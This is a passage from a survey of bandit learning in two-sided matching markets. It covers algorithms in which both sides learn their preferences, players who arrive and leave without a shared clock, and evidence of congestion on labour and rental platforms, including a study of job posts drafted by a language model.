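Most of the methods so far assume the arms know which players they prefer. But a freelancer who has never worked for an employer can't know whether that employer gives clear instructions or pays on time. If the arms have to learn too, the winner of a collision depends on the arm's estimates at that moment, so a player can no longer infer from a lost collision how the arm truly ranks it. Suppose an arm gets a mean reward of 0.6 from p1 and 0.5 from p2, with noise of variance one. After ten jobs for each, the arm has a 41% chance of ranking them in the wrong order. After 100 jobs for each, the chance is still 24%.

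Errors on the two sides can also reinforce each other. If the arm wrongly turns p1 down, p1 may stop approaching it, leaving the arm with no more samples of p1 to correct the mistake. Something similar happened in Das and Kamenica's simulated dating market, where women stopped asking a man who had refused them and never found out that he would now accept.

### When a rejection may be a mistake

*Converging to Stability in Two-Sided Bandits* (Pokharel and Das, 2023) extends CA-UCB, in which players rule out any arm that has just served someone the arm ranks above them. CA-UCB requires every player to know the arms' rankings, and the paper removes that requirement in two steps.

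In the first, the arms know their own rankings but the players don't. Each player starts by assuming that it is every arm's favourite. When it loses a collision, it records that the arm prefers the winner, and from then on it avoids that arm whenever that rival has just held it. One loss to a given rival at a given arm is enough, so ten players competing for ten arms need at most 450 lost collisions in total. Like CA-UCB, this method, called OCA-UCB, converges to a stable matching.

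OCA-UCB can fail badly if the arms are still learning. An arm that cannot yet tell which of two players is better may reject the better one, and that player would then wrongly defer to its rival permanently. Pokharel and Das therefore use PCA-SCA in the second step, a different method in which nobody draws a final conclusion from a single result.

An arm keeps a confidence interval for each player. When several players approach, it finds the one with the highest upper bound and chooses at random among all those whose intervals overlap that player's. Once the intervals are separate, it always takes the best. Each player, meanwhile, records the share x of collisions it has won against each rival at each arm. It approaches the arm with the highest product of upper confidence bound and f(x), where x is its record against whoever held the arm in the last round and

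f(x) = (1 − e^(−κx)) / (1 − e^(−κ/2)) for x up to 0.5, and 1 above that

The women in the dating simulation also multiplied a man's value by their chance of success, but f adds optimism. While an arm is choosing at random, a player wins about half its collisions whatever its true rank, so f gives a 50% record the same weight as a perfect one. The parameter κ sets how slowly a player gives up on an arm. A player who has won 10% of its collisions multiplies the arm's bound by 0.24 if κ is 1 and by 0.64 if κ is 10. As in CA-UCB, players sometimes repeat their last choice so that they don't all move at once.

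The arms' early, unreliable choices stay in a player's record for a long time. Pokharel and Das prove that if the arms' choices become reliable after T rounds, then t rounds later the records that matter are probably off by at most T/(T + t). After 1,000 unreliable rounds, it takes another 9,000 rounds to bring that limit down to 10%. From some point on, the players behave exactly as they would under CA-UCB, so they reach a stable matching.

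This proof shows convergence but does not bound regret. Its guarantee that the arms have learned their rankings applies only once every pair has matched more than about 6 log t / Δ² times, where Δ is the arms' smallest gap. This condition is demanding because a UCB player tries an arm it clearly dislikes far less often than that.

### Exploring on a schedule

A rota avoids this problem because it gives both sides samples regardless of what they currently believe. The difficulty is knowing when to stop, and Pagare and Ghosh gave two answers in 2023. One applies when everyone can write on and read a shared blackboard. Players and arms announce when they are sure of their rankings, and the market can then run Gale-Shapley. According to *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets via Super Stability* (Basu, 2025), this gives player-optimal regret of order K log T / Δ², the same as when only the players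 learn, although Δ must now cover the arms' gaps too.

Their other method, CA-ETC, uses no communication at all. The game runs in epochs, each of which begins with exploration and then commits to a matching. *A Survey on Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* gives its regret as order

T₀ (K log T / (T₀Δ²))^(1/γ) + T₀ (T/T₀)^γ

where T₀ is the length of the initial epoch and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that everyone agrees on beforehand. With γ = 1/2, each epoch is four times as long as the last, while the time spent exploring only doubles. The first term covers the epochs in which exploration is still too short to get the rankings right, and the second is the exploration itself, which never stops because nobody can tell that it is no longer needed.

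For five arms, a gap of 0.1, a million rounds and T₀ = 2,000, the formula gives about 69,000, compared with 6,900 for the blackboard. Both figures omit constants. The second term grows tenfold when the game is a hundred times longer. Players in Basu and colleagues' phased explore-then-commit had the opposite problem of exploring too little.

Zhang and Fang (2024), in *Decentralized Two-Sided Bandit Learning in Matching Market*, achieved player-optimal regret of order log T without a blackboard, any special preference structure or letting players see who won. Players explore the arms in rotation and then commit. The arms need only try to maximise their own rewards. Coordination is hard because players must communicate through arms whose responses are unreliable. In the layered method of Zhang, Wang and Fang (2022), for example, a player sends a message by taking an arm that prefers the sender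 to the receiver. An arm still unsure of its preferences might accept the receiver instead, and the message would be lost.

Zhang and Fang show that the proposing side still gets its best stable matching, as in classical Gale-Shapley, even when nobody knows their preferences at the start. But Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decentralized Bandits without Global Clock for Dynamic Matching Market* that this method and CA-ETC need everyone to start together. Their paper extends two-sided learning to players who arrive and leave.

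### Stopping before the rankings are complete

With the blackboard, the rota continues until the participants have ranked everyone who might matter, so the closest comparison determines how long it lasts. Often that comparison doesn't affect the matching. In the market below, adapted from an example of Basu's, each cell gives the player's value first and the arm's second.

| | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
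| p1 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.90 |
| p2 | 0.10 / 0.91 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.10 |
| p3 | 0.80 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.91 | 0.90 / 0.91 |

The only stable matching is p1 with a1, p2 with a2 and p3 with a3. Suppose that after some exploration every player and arm can detect differences of 0.7 or more, but not smaller ones. Player p1 then knows that a3 is its worst arm but can't tell whether a1 or a2 is better. Arm a1 knows that p3 is its worst player but can't rank p1 and p2. Each of the others can likewise identify its worst option but can't rank the other two.

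A pair can't block the matching if one of the two is known to prefer its present partner. Player p1 and arm a2 can't block it because a2 knows it prefers p2, and p1 and a3 can't because p1 knows it prefers a1. The other four possible pairs are ruled out in the same way. The matching is therefore super-stable, meaning that it is stable however the open comparisons turn out.

Running ordinary Gale-Shapley and breaking unresolved comparisons arbitrarily guarantees only a weakly stable matching. No two participants are yet known to prefer each other to their current partners, but further learning may reveal a pair who do, called a blocking pair.

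Basu's platform looks for a super-stable matching in every round. It uses a version of Gale-Shapley in which each player proposes to every arm that could still be its best. An arm keeps a player only if it knows that player is better than everyone else who has ever proposed to it. Otherwise, it rejects the candidates it cannot rank against each other. In the example, a1 gets proposals from p1 and p3 and keeps p1, a2 gets proposals from p1 and p2 and keeps p2, and a3 gets proposals from p2 and p3 and keeps p3. If the procedure fails, the platform uses the round for the next step of a rota.

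The expected number of rounds without a stable matching is at most

K + 2π²NK/3 + 96K log T / Δ_A²

This also limits the pessimal regret of every player and arm, since all values lie between 0 and 1. Different sets of comparisons can certify a stable matching. The admissible gap, Δ_A, is the smallest difference that participants must be able to detect when they use the easiest such set. In the example, Δ_A is 0.8, while the smallest gap in the market is 0.01. Over a million rounds, the last term is about 6,200, but it would be 40 million if the smallest gap replaced Δ_A.

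The example is extreme, and in some markets the two gaps are equal. In Basu's simulation of a random market with eight players, eight arms and gaps between 0.2 and 0.5, the method still had clearly lower regret than a centralised version of explore-then-Gale-Shapley. The drawback is that the platform uses whichever stable matching it can certify, which may not be the players' best. Athanasopoulos, George and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Probably Correct Optimal Stable Matching under Two-Sided Uncertainty*, study how a platform can identify the optimal one instead.

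Some learning is unavoidable in most markets. If there are more arms than players, each player has to try every arm that is in no stable matching often enough to be sure that it isn't better. Suppose rewards are either 0 or 1, a player's best stable partner is worth 0.5 to it, and a spare arm is worth 0.4. By Basu's lower bound, that arm alone then requires about 50 log T rounds with an unstable matching. The lower bound is zero, however, in a two-by-two market where the players have different favourites and each arm prefers the player who likes it less, because both possible matchings are stable.

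### Two shared flags

Without a platform, Basu's players and arms carry out the proposals themselves by sending messages. They share two on-off flags that anyone can set and read. One shows that the current attempt at a matching is over, and the other whether it succeeded. During an attempt, which takes at most N² + 1 rounds, everyone stays on the rota or with the partner from the last successful attempt.

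The regret bound includes an additional term of order N³K that doesn't depend on T. With ten players and ten arms, this term is about 66,000 rounds, which is a lot for a short game but negligible for a long enough one.

The two flags require more communication than their number suggests, because the participants reset and read them several times in every round, in a fixed order. Players can also propose to several arms at once by message, separately from the match they are in. Basu states that the bound doesn't count any of this communication as lost time. On a freelancing site, where people can take days to answer an offer, the messages might take longer than the jobs, so the result suits automated markets better.

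### Islands of stable matchings

*Islands of Stability* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses super-stability as a stopping rule for a different kind of feedback. Participants see only the noisy result of a comparison between two partners, never a numerical reward. The intended application is routing requests among large language models, where a user may be able to say which of two answers was better but not score either one.

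A partial ranking represents every complete ranking consistent with it. In the three-by-three market, before anything is known, there are 6⁶, or 46,656, possible combinations of complete rankings. Once each participant has identified its worst partner, only 2⁶, or 64, remain. Each combination has its own set of stable matchings, linked by known exchanges of partners in a structure called a lattice. Liu and colleagues group lattices into an island if they share a stable matching. All 64 remaining lattices contain the matching p1–a1, p2–a2, p3–a3, so they form one island, and there is no need to find out which of the 64 combinations is true.

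Their simpler algorithm, P2ETG, learns from comparisons until it can reach a stable matching. The other, PrefLID, uses the islands to decide which comparisons are worth making. Both have regret that grows more slowly than T. Computation could be a problem because ten participants on each side start with about 10¹³¹ combinations, so Liu and colleagues limit how many the algorithm examines.

### Arms that are equally good

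Some comparisons never resolve because the two arms are tied. In Basu's example, a tie between a1 and a2 for p1 would be harmless because the matching doesn't depend on that comparison. But if a certificate depends on comparing two tied arms, the rota never ends. Explore-then-Gale-Shapley also never stops exploring when a player's best arms are tied, and its regret then grows in proportion to T.

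Kong, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Indifference*, remove the need to decide when to stop exploring. The arms know their own rankings, so again only the players are learning. In every round, the arms propose in order of preference. A player with several offers rejects any arm it knows to be worse than another on offer, then accepts the remaining arm it has matched with least often. The player drops worse arms as it learns that they are worse, and it loses nothing by continuing to alternate among equally good ones.

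One example has three players. Player p1 likes a1 and a2 equally and a3 least, p2 likes a1 best and the other two equally, and p3 ranks them a1, a2, a3. All three arms prefer p1, so p1 gets an offer from each. It learns to discard a3 and then alternates between a1 and a2. When p1 has a2, the others can compete for a1, and when it has a1, the others are left with a2 and a3. The matching keeps changing, but it is stable every time once the players know their real preferences.

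Regret is of order NK log T / Δ², where Δ is now the smallest nonzero gap. Kong and colleagues measure regret against the worst arm a player has in any stable matching. This standard is weaker than the shares that Lin, Merlis and colleagues try to guarantee in markets with ties, but it avoids their limit on how long the rota may last. The method also works without a platform if players can see all the matches.

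CA-UCB can fail under ties for another reason. In a stable matching, a player has no reason to leave for an arm that is only as good as its own. But the upper confidence bounds of equally good arms keep changing order, so CA-UCB players do make such moves. Kong and colleagues give a three-player market in which p1 and p2 both move to an arm they like as much as their current one, and p2's move displaces p3, who ends the round with nothing.

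Endless alternation is harmless in the model because the model has no penalty for switching. An employer who has to brief a new freelancer at each switch would rather pick one of two equally good freelancers and keep them.

### Interviews

In the models so far, a player can sample an arm only by matching with it, which uses up the round. Real employers and applicants usually have easier ways to learn about each other, such as a profile, a screening call or a short trial task. *Two-Sided Time-Independent Regret for Matching Markets with Limited Interviews* calls all of these interviews. In each round, every player interviews with a few arms, and both sides of each interview get a noisy sample of what a match would be worth. The player then applies to one of those arms and earns a reward only if the application is accepted.

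Two interviews per round are enough to stop regret from growing with T. One is with the arm the player intends to apply to, and the other follows a rota that reaches every arm once in K rounds. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the chance of putting two arms in the wrong order after n interviews with each is at most exp(−nΔ²). By round t, the rota alone has provided about t/K interviews with each arm. Adding up the chance of an error over all rounds gives

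sum over t of exp(−tΔ²/K) ≈ K/Δ²

With ten arms and a gap of 0.1, a player misranks a given pair of arms in at most about 1,000 rounds on average, even if the game never ends. A player without interviews can't achieve this, because sampling an arm it believes is worse means giving up a round with one it believes is better.

The table gives the regret bounds when both sides are learning. The bounds in the rows marked "mutually best pairs" hold under Maheshwari and colleagues' condition that every smaller market contains such a pair.

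| Who chooses the interviews | What players see of other matches | Interviews per round | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A central allocator | Not needed | 2 | NK²/Δ² |
| Players who coordinate, mutually best pairs | Which arms are vacant | 2 | N³K²/Δ² |
| Players who coordinate, any market | Which arms are vacant | 2 | N⁴K²/Δ² |
| Players on their own, mutually best pairs | Vacancies and changes of partner | 2 | N³K²/Δ² |
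| Players on their own, any market | Vacancies and changes of partner | 3 | N⁵K⁴/(εΔ²) |

The central allocator runs Gale-Shapley on everyone's current averages and achieves low player-optimal regret. In the last row, players' applications may cycle as they do under CA-UCB, so each player reserves a third interview for the arm it last applied to and sometimes applies there again. This introduces a factor of 1/ε, which is about 10²⁰⁹ for three players and three arms at the best setting.

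Regret that doesn't depend on T can still be large. Leaving out constants, the central allocator's bound is lower than the blackboard method's K log T / Δ² only when log T exceeds NK. With ten players and ten arms, that takes about 10⁴³ rounds. The allocator's bound may be too high, since the known lower bound is NK/Δ², ten times smaller in this case. Free samples must help in practice, but the proofs don't yet show by how much over a realistic number of rounds.

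### Leaving a place vacant

Interviews let an arm discover that it has hired the wrong player, but the right one may no longer be applying. Suppose p1 and p2 both prefer a1, a1 truly prefers p1, and a2 prefers p2. Early on, a1 wrongly ranks p2 first, so it takes p2, and p1 settles for a2. In later interviews, a1 learns of its mistake, but p1 has no way of knowing this. If a1 has to hire whoever applies, the matching does not change.

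The remedy is to let a1 reject everyone for one round, which leaves it without a partner for that round. An arm does this when a player it has rejected since its last vacancy now looks better than its best current applicant. Arms that know their preferences from the start never need to do this. All the players can see that a1 is vacant. Player p2, having been rejected, moves to a2 and displaces p1, who goes back to a1.

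Players can use vacancies as signals too. In the coordinated version, they spend 3N² rounds (300 for ten players) working out a matching through real applications, and then stay with it. If a player later notices that its preferences have changed, it doesn't apply anywhere for a round. When the others see the unexpected vacancy, they start again. They can't tell this signal from an arm that is deferring, so they respond to both the same way.

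### When everyone wants the same interview

Players can apply only to arms they have interviewed with, so their choice of interviews also limits whom they can match with in that round. If ten players all interview with the same two arms, at most two of them will find a partner, however much they have learned. More interviews would give each player other arms to apply to, but would also take up more of the arms' time.

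The model puts no limit on the number of interviews an arm can give, so only applications can collide. A footnote compares the interviews to an open house or a careers fair. The assumption is reasonable when an interview means viewing a profile page, but less so when it means a screening call, since a manager can hold only so many of those in a week.

A limit on how many players an arm can interview per round would matter little under the central allocator. The rota and the matching each assign players to different arms, so no arm ever has more than two interviews in a round. When players choose for themselves, all ten might request an interview with the same popular arm. If that arm could interview only two, the other eight would lose both the sample and the chance to apply, as in an ordinary collision. The proof that regret doesn't grow with T relies on every player interviewing with every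 arm once in K rounds, so it would not carry over to such a market without some way to share out the interviews.

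## Players who arrive and leave without notice, from 2022

Nearly all the methods so far assume that the same players stay in the market throughout and that an arm's average value to each of them never changes. Neither assumption suits a freelancing site, where employers constantly join and leave and freelancers get better or worse at their work. Matching-market researchers relaxed the assumption of fixed values first, although *Adaptive Bandit Algorithms for Contextual Matching Markets* describes work on changing preferences as still limited.

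### Values that drift or jump

*Decentralized Competing Bandits in Non-Stationary Matching Markets* (Ghosh, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2022) studies markets where all arms rank the players in the same order and each mean reward can change by at most a known amount δ per round. Ordinary UCB does badly in these markets because it gives old rewards as much weight as new ones. In the paper's method, a player tries the arms in turn, compares only recent results, commits to an arm for a limited time once it is clearly ahead, and then explores again. Two means can approach each other by at most 2δ per round, so with δ = 0.00001 a lead of 0.1 lasts at least 5,000 rounds.

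As in ranked markets with fixed rewards, p2 has to leave its arm whenever p1 explores. Ghosh and colleagues call this forced exploration. It ends once p1 has settled if rewards are fixed, but recurs if they drift.

Their proof divides the game into blocks of about (K log T)^(1/3) / δ^(2/3) rounds. In each block, p2 can lose on the order of K log T / λ², where λ is p1's smallest gap during the block. Ignoring constants, this is less than the block's length only if the drift δ is below λ³ / (K log T). With ten arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the limit is about 0.000007 per round. At that rate, a mean takes about 14,000 rounds to move by 0.1. The players also need a shared blackboard to post their commitments on. Without one, they must infer from collisions what higher-ranked players are doing, and the drift must be about K times slower.

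Muthirayan, Maheshwari and colleagues (2022), in *Competing Bandits in Time Varying Matching Markets*, allow any preferences and sudden changes in the players' mean rewards. They use Liu, Mania and Jordan's UCB platform, but make all players discard their data every √(T/L) rounds, where L is the total number of changes. Regret against the player-pessimal matching is of order √(LT) × (1 + 1/Δ²), up to logarithmic factors, so it grows more slowly than T if L grows slowly enough.

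The restart formula does not depend on the gap. With 100 changes in a million rounds, players restart every 100 rounds, which is too often to detect a gap of 0.1 reliably. The bound is then about a million, so it guarantees nothing. With a gap of 0.5, it is about 50,000. If the platform doesn't know L, the bound covers only the players' combined regret and has an extra term of order T^(3/4).

The method from Ghosh and colleagues requires gradual change, whereas Muthirayan and colleagues assume that a player's arms are always at least Δ apart, so one arm can overtake another only by a jump. Both methods still assume a fixed set of players.

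### Why a departure goes unnoticed

A late arrival disrupts any rota that relies on a fixed list of players and a common start. When a player joins the market, each existing player's best stable partner stays the same or gets worse, and a player that loses its partner finds out at once because the arm rejects it. When a player leaves, the others' best stable partners stay the same or get better, but players who have already finished exploring get no signal of the change.

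Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two players, p and q, and two arms, a and b. Both players prefer a. Arm a prefers p and arm b prefers q, so p gets a and q gets b. If p leaves, q should move to a. But b accepts q in every round whether or not p has left, so q can find out only by approaching a. If p is still there, q loses the collision and goes without a partner for that round.

Suppose a is worth 0.9 to q and b is worth 0.5. q loses 0.5 on each wasted visit to a, but if p leaves and q doesn't notice, q loses 0.4 in every later round. If q checks a once every 100 rounds and p never leaves, q loses 5,000 over a million rounds, and the loss grows in proportion to T. To avoid that, q has to check less and less often, but then q takes longer to notice if p leaves late.

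### Learning without a shared clock

At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Gao and colleagues presented two methods in which each player counts only the rounds since its own arrival. The first is for markets where players join but never leave and the arms already know their preferences.

Each player starts at a random arm and steps through the arms in a fixed order. If an arm rejects it, the player keeps trying that arm for up to K rounds. At most K − 1 other players are exploring, and each moves on after one success and needs a full cycle to return, so they can't block the player for that long. After K rejections in a row, the player can conclude that someone the arm prefers has settled there, and it drops the arm permanently. This is safe because later arrivals can only add competition. Regret is of order K² log T / Δ², K times the bound for explore-then-Gale-Shapley.

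If players can leave, dropping an arm permanently is no longer safe. The second method, in which both sides learn, keeps dropped arms on a separate list. A settled player sometimes tries a random arm that it might like better than its own, which Gao and colleagues call a Restless Ping. In round t of the player's own clock, it does this with probability

t^(−1/K) × (log t)^(−(K−2)/K)

In one example, p1 is matched with a1, and p2 with its second choice, a2. A newcomer that a2 prefers to p2 then takes a2, and p2 learns of this from the rejections and moves to a3. Later p1 leaves, which p2 discovers only when it pings its favourite, a1, and a1 accepts it.

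If a ping fails, the player also gives up its own arm and explores for about 48 log t / Δ² rounds. Like the dropouts in Shah and colleagues' method, this lets players escape from a stable matching that is not their best. Two players who each hold the other's favourite arm can swap if both give up their arms at about the same time. Some swaps involve up to K players, who must all ping at around the same time, and the chance of this is roughly proportional to the Kth power of the ping probability. For such swaps to remain likely in the long run, the ping probability can't fall much faster than t^(−1/K).

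Each player's regret is of order

K × T^(1−1/K) × (log T)^(2/K) / Δ²

The exponent of T in the bound is 0.5 for two arms and 0.9 for ten. With a gap of 0.1 and ignoring constants, the bound falls below T after about 10 million rounds for two arms and about 6 × 10³³ rounds for ten. With ten arms, a settled player still pings in about 3% of rounds after a million rounds, and one failed ping can keep it exploring for about 66,000 rounds.

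In simulations with 15 arms, Gao and colleagues made players ping a tenth as often as the formula requires. After each arrival or departure, regret rose briefly and then stopped growing. Zhang and Fang's method and CA-ETC, both designed for a fixed set of players, settled faster at first but got stuck in poor matchings after the population changed.

Gao and colleagues conjectured that the factor T^(1−1/K) was almost the best possible. In October 2026, Chen, Gao and Zhang, all from the same group, showed that log T is enough.

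### Gathering everyone before rematching

Instead of waiting for players to explore at the same time by chance, Chen and colleagues have one player bring the others together. Their first protocol, self-calibrating deferred acceptance, is for markets where everyone knows their own preferences. (Deferred acceptance is another name for the Gale-Shapley algorithm.)

1. **Seeking.** New players, and players whose time with their present arm has run out, approach arm 0, which serves as a meeting point. Of the players present, the one arm 0 likes best becomes the leader.
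2. **Sweeping.** After K² + 5K + 1 acceptances in a row at arm 0, the leader visits every other arm, returning to arm 0 between visits. If an arm prefers the leader to its current player, that player loses its place and goes to arm 0. If the arm prefers its current player, the leader keeps repeating the sweep until that player's time runs out. Once every arm has accepted the leader in a single sweep, all the other players are at arm 0.
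3. **Proposing.** The leader moves to arm 1, which frees arm 0 for the next player in its ranking. After two acceptances in a row, that player follows the leader, and so on down the ranking. Each player then approaches its favourite arm and moves down its list after rejections, as in Gale-Shapley.
4. **Replaying.** Each player stays with the arm it ended up with for a certain number of rounds and then goes back to seeking. If the arm rejects it before then, it goes back at once.

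The replay lasts at most

4K² + 20K + 8 + 2 × (rounds between the ends of the player's last two proposal stages)

This rule keeps the players synchronized without a shared clock. Suppose one player's clock reads 5,000 at the end of one proposal stage and 7,000 at the end of the next, while a later arrival's clock reads 1,200 and 3,200. Both players measure an interval of 2,000 rounds, so with ten arms both replay for 4,608 rounds.

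Let a be the meeting point in the market with p and q. When q's replay ends, it approaches a. If p has left, a accepts q 15 times in a row, and q then sweeps the arms, proposes to a and stays there. If p is still present, the two players go through the proposals again and return to their old partners. This interruption lasts at most 36 rounds.

For K arms, an interruption lasts at most 2K² + 14K rounds, or 340 for ten arms. Each replay is more than twice as long as the last, so interruptions become rarer. With ten arms, once the players are synchronized and the population has stopped changing, a million rounds contain at most ten interruptions, which together last at most 3,400 rounds. A hundred million rounds contain at most 17 interruptions.

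Chen and colleagues measure performance by mismatch cost, which is the number of rounds in which the matching differs from the player-optimal matching for the players then present. If t* is the round of the last arrival or departure, the mismatch cost is of order

t* + K² log T

The proof guarantees recovery by round 27(t* + 1) + 78H, where t* is the round of the last change, H is 4K² + 20K + 8, and K is the number of arms. The first term can be large because, in a market that has been quiet for a while, a replay lasts roughly as long as the market has existed, and the remaining players can take that long to notice a departure. With ten arms, recovery is guaranteed by about round 317,000 if the last change comes at round 10,000, and by just over round 1,100,000 if it comes at round 40,000.

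### Fast recovery against an undisturbed matching

Shorter replays would reveal departures sooner but interrupt correct matchings more often. Chen and colleagues prove that every protocol, including randomized ones, has this trade-off.

Their proof compares two versions of a market, one in which player p leaves and one in which p stays. Player q sees the same results in both until it approaches a. Suppose a protocol guarantees that, after any departure, the matching will on average be right in at least half of the next 1,000 rounds. Then q must approach a often enough to notice a departure, even if p never leaves. When p stays, these approaches cause an average of at least half a mismatched round in every 1,001 rounds, or about 500 in a million. If the time allowed for recovery instead grows in proportion to the market's age, the minimum is only about nine mismatched rounds in the first million.

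The table shows how the unavoidable loss from checking depends on the recovery time, for a fixed number of arms and with constants left out.

| Time allowed to recover from a change in round t | Mismatched rounds from checking, over T rounds |
|---|---|
| t | log T |
| t log t | log T / log log T |
| t² | log log T |

With longer replays, the protocol can achieve each of these rates, up to a factor of K². The slower options save little in practice, because log T is already small. With a recovery time of t², players could take on the order of a million rounds to respond to a departure in round 1,000.

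Losses while the population is still changing are also unavoidable. Suppose a coin toss decides in each round whether a rival that arm a prefers to player q will appear for that round only. Player q must choose an arm before knowing the result, so it chooses wrongly at least half the time on average. Every protocol therefore has a loss of order t* in some market.

### When preferences are unknown too

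Chen and colleagues' second protocol, self-calibrating preference certification, is for markets where both sides are still learning, so a rejection no longer shows how an arm ranks a player.

Arms switch between two ways of choosing players. While players are gathering, an arm mostly serves them in its own fixed order, which need not reflect their value to it. This lets arm 0 pick a leader before it has learned anything about the players. After two rounds in a row with no proposals, an arm starts choosing by confidence bounds. Among the players present who might be the best, it serves the one it has served least recently.

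Players explore the arms they can't yet rank, and drop an arm from the current attempt only after it has rejected them K times in a row. If a player ends the attempt accepted by an arm it has identified as its best remaining option, it waits longer before the next attempt. If it is still unsure, it tries again after a short fixed wait. Players therefore use early attempts mainly to collect samples, and begin the long replays once they know enough.

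The expected mismatch cost is of order

t* + K⁴ log T / Δ²

where Δ is the smallest gap on either side among the players who remain at the end. The protocol doesn't need to know T, t* or Δ, whereas Gao and colleagues' method needs information about the gaps. With ten arms, a gap of 0.1 and constants left out, the second term falls below T after about 17 million rounds. That is still a long time, but far less than the 6 × 10³³ rounds for the earlier method.

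Even without arrivals or departures, some markets have a long-run mismatch loss of at least (K − 1) log₂ T / (4Δ²). The dependence on T and Δ therefore can't be improved in general, but the factor K⁴ may be larger than necessary.

### Changes that have to stop

Both protocols assume that the population changes only finitely many times. If an employer joins or leaves every few thousand rounds for as long as the site exists, t* is always close to T, and the bound allows a mismatch in almost every round. A busy freelancing site is closer to this case than to a market that eventually settles. Gao and colleagues suggest studying arrivals and departures that slow down but never stop, and combining them with drifting preferences. Chen and colleagues' protocols assume fixed preferences.

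There can also be at most K players at any time. For radio channels, *Decentralized Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (2025) studies players who join and leave without knowing the time, and allows at most K/2 of them at once. In Chen and colleagues' model, arms never leave, and players all act in the same rounds even though they have no shared clock.

Every player must also follow the protocol. Suppose arm 0's top-ranked player stays on arm 0 because it is that player's favourite arm. As the other players' replays run out, they go to arm 0 and are rejected every time. The protocol requires them to keep trying, so they remain unmatched for as long as that player stays.

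## Congestion on labour platforms and in markets of AI agents

In Chen and colleagues' protocols, players come and go but the arms never leave. On a freelancing site, the arms are the freelancers, and they leave too, often because somebody has hired them, while their profiles may look unchanged. Economists who study such sites mostly measure wasted effort instead of regret, counting applications that nobody reads and offers to people who have already taken another job.

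### Screening people who already have a job

*Managing congestion in matching markets* (Arnosti, Johari and Kanoria, 2021) models a labour market in which both sides pay to search. Each employer posts a job and closes it after a fixed time. Applicants choose how many applications to send and pay for each one. When a job closes, the employer can pay to screen applicants, learn which are suitable, and make offers. Applicants must answer an offer immediately, and they leave the market when they accept one. Employers can't see who has left, so they may pay to screen someone who is no longer available.

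Screening applicants who then reject the offer can cost an employer as much as the hire is worth. If screening costs $20 a person and one applicant in four is suitable, an employer spends $80 on average to find a suitable one. If suitable applicants get five offers each and can accept only one, four offers in five fail, and the average cost of a hire rises to $400. An employer who values the hire at $400 then gains nothing, on average, from entering the market.

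Arnosti and colleagues call a market like this screening-limited, meaning that applying takes little effort and there are enough jobs for most applicants. When all employers are alike, their gains fall to zero and some leave. In an application-limited market, screening takes little effort and the applicants bear the loss. With 100 applicants for 50 jobs, anyone who sends ten applications instead of five improves their own chances. If everyone does so, the applicants do twice the work for the same 50 hires.

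A cap on applications helps employers in the screening-limited market because fewer of them compete for each applicant. In the example, if suitable applicants get two and a half offers each instead of five, the cost of a hire falls from $400 to $200. Each applicant sends fewer applications, but so do their rivals, which makes each application more likely to succeed. Arnosti and colleagues find that a cap reduces the number of matches only slightly, while applicants save the cost of the extra applications, so both sides can end up better off.

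A higher application fee has the same effect on employers as a cap on applications, but it leaves applicants worse off unless the platform returns the money or a longer application form makes screening easier. A wage set by the platform can achieve the same total welfare as any cap, though a cap may be better for applicants. Elance and oDesk, which merged to form Upwork, used to limit how many applications a freelancer could send in a given period. Upwork later switched to charging for applications through credits called Connects.

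The model is relevant to the losses from a failed approach, but not to how participants learn, because employers who find out whether an applicant is suitable have no later rounds in which to use that information. The bandit model severely caps approaches at one arm per player per round, so it leaves out the congestion that arises when each person sends twenty requests at once. The model with interviews leaves out the cost of screening, which is what drives employers out of the market here.

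A platform can also restrict who makes contact first. Kanoria and Saban study a market where people must spend effort to learn how much they value each potential partner. They find that if one side is larger, the platform should allow only the smaller side to make contact, which gives people on the larger side more choice. This argument is about saving search effort and depends on which side is smaller, whereas Hosseini and his co-authors argued for letting the arms propose because it saves samples.

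### Requests to unavailable partners

The best-known field evidence comes from the economist Andrey Fradkin's work on Airbnb, where guests ask hosts for a room. Arnosti and colleagues report his finding that hosts rejected or ignored 49% of inquiries and that only 15% led to a booking.

In a 2017 research brief for MIT IDE, a centre for research on the digital economy, Fradkin uses searches in a large US city between August 2013 and July 2014 to distinguish three reasons for rejection. In over 10% of cases, the site still listed a room that was unavailable. Hosts also turned down guests or trips they didn't want. Third, several guests sometimes tried to book the same place at once, but this was relatively rare.

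Only the third reason is a collision in the strict sense. Many of the unavailable rooms are more like an arm on which another player has already settled, as when q in Chen and colleagues' example checks whether p has left. Others involved no rival, because the host had not updated the calendar. The evidence suggests that, for a site like Airbnb, methods for finding out who is free matter more than methods for keeping simultaneous requests apart. The site can do much of the work of showing who is free by keeping its listings current, which no player in the bandit model can do for the others.

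Rejection also seems to do more harm than the theory assumes. Fradkin found that a guest whose first inquiry failed was 50% less likely to book anything, and that some guests left even though good rooms remained. Bandit players try again after losing a collision. If half of them gave up instead, those players would also lose the value of every later round, and a method that explores for thousands of rounds would lose most of its players before it had learned anything.

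The same thing happens with freelancers. Arnosti and colleagues cite a study of oDesk by the economist John Horton, in which employers invited workers to apply but often couldn't tell who was busy. The best workers turned down many invitations because they already had too much work. Employers whose invitations failed were much less likely to hire anyone, even though they had many substitutes, whereas employers in the theory would move down their list.

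### Job posts written by AI

If people send too many applications because applying is easy, tools that make writing easier could make congestion worse. Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, tested this with employers in an online labour market. They offered a randomly chosen group a first draft of their job post written by a language model. These employers were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but the number of matches did not increase.

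The additional posts came from employers who were less serious about hiring. Posts in the treated group were also more generic and less informative, so jobseekers had more trouble telling which employers were serious and spent time on applications that did not lead to jobs.

*More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, has slightly different figures but gives a sense of how much effort this wasted. Posting increased by 20% in the treated group. Treated employers who posted a job received 5% more applications and were 18% less likely to hire. Together, these figures imply that the treated group received about 26% more applications in total (1.20 × 1.05) and made about 2% fewer hires (1.20 × 0.82).

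Wiles told MIT Sloan that, because of AI, an employer's effort no longer showed how serious the employer was about the job. The AI drafts were all about the same length, and the posts on which employers had spent the least time attracted more applicants. Wiles suggested charging employers a small fee, perhaps 10 cents or a dollar. This resembles the application fees in Arnosti and colleagues' model, but it would mainly deter people who don't intend to hire.

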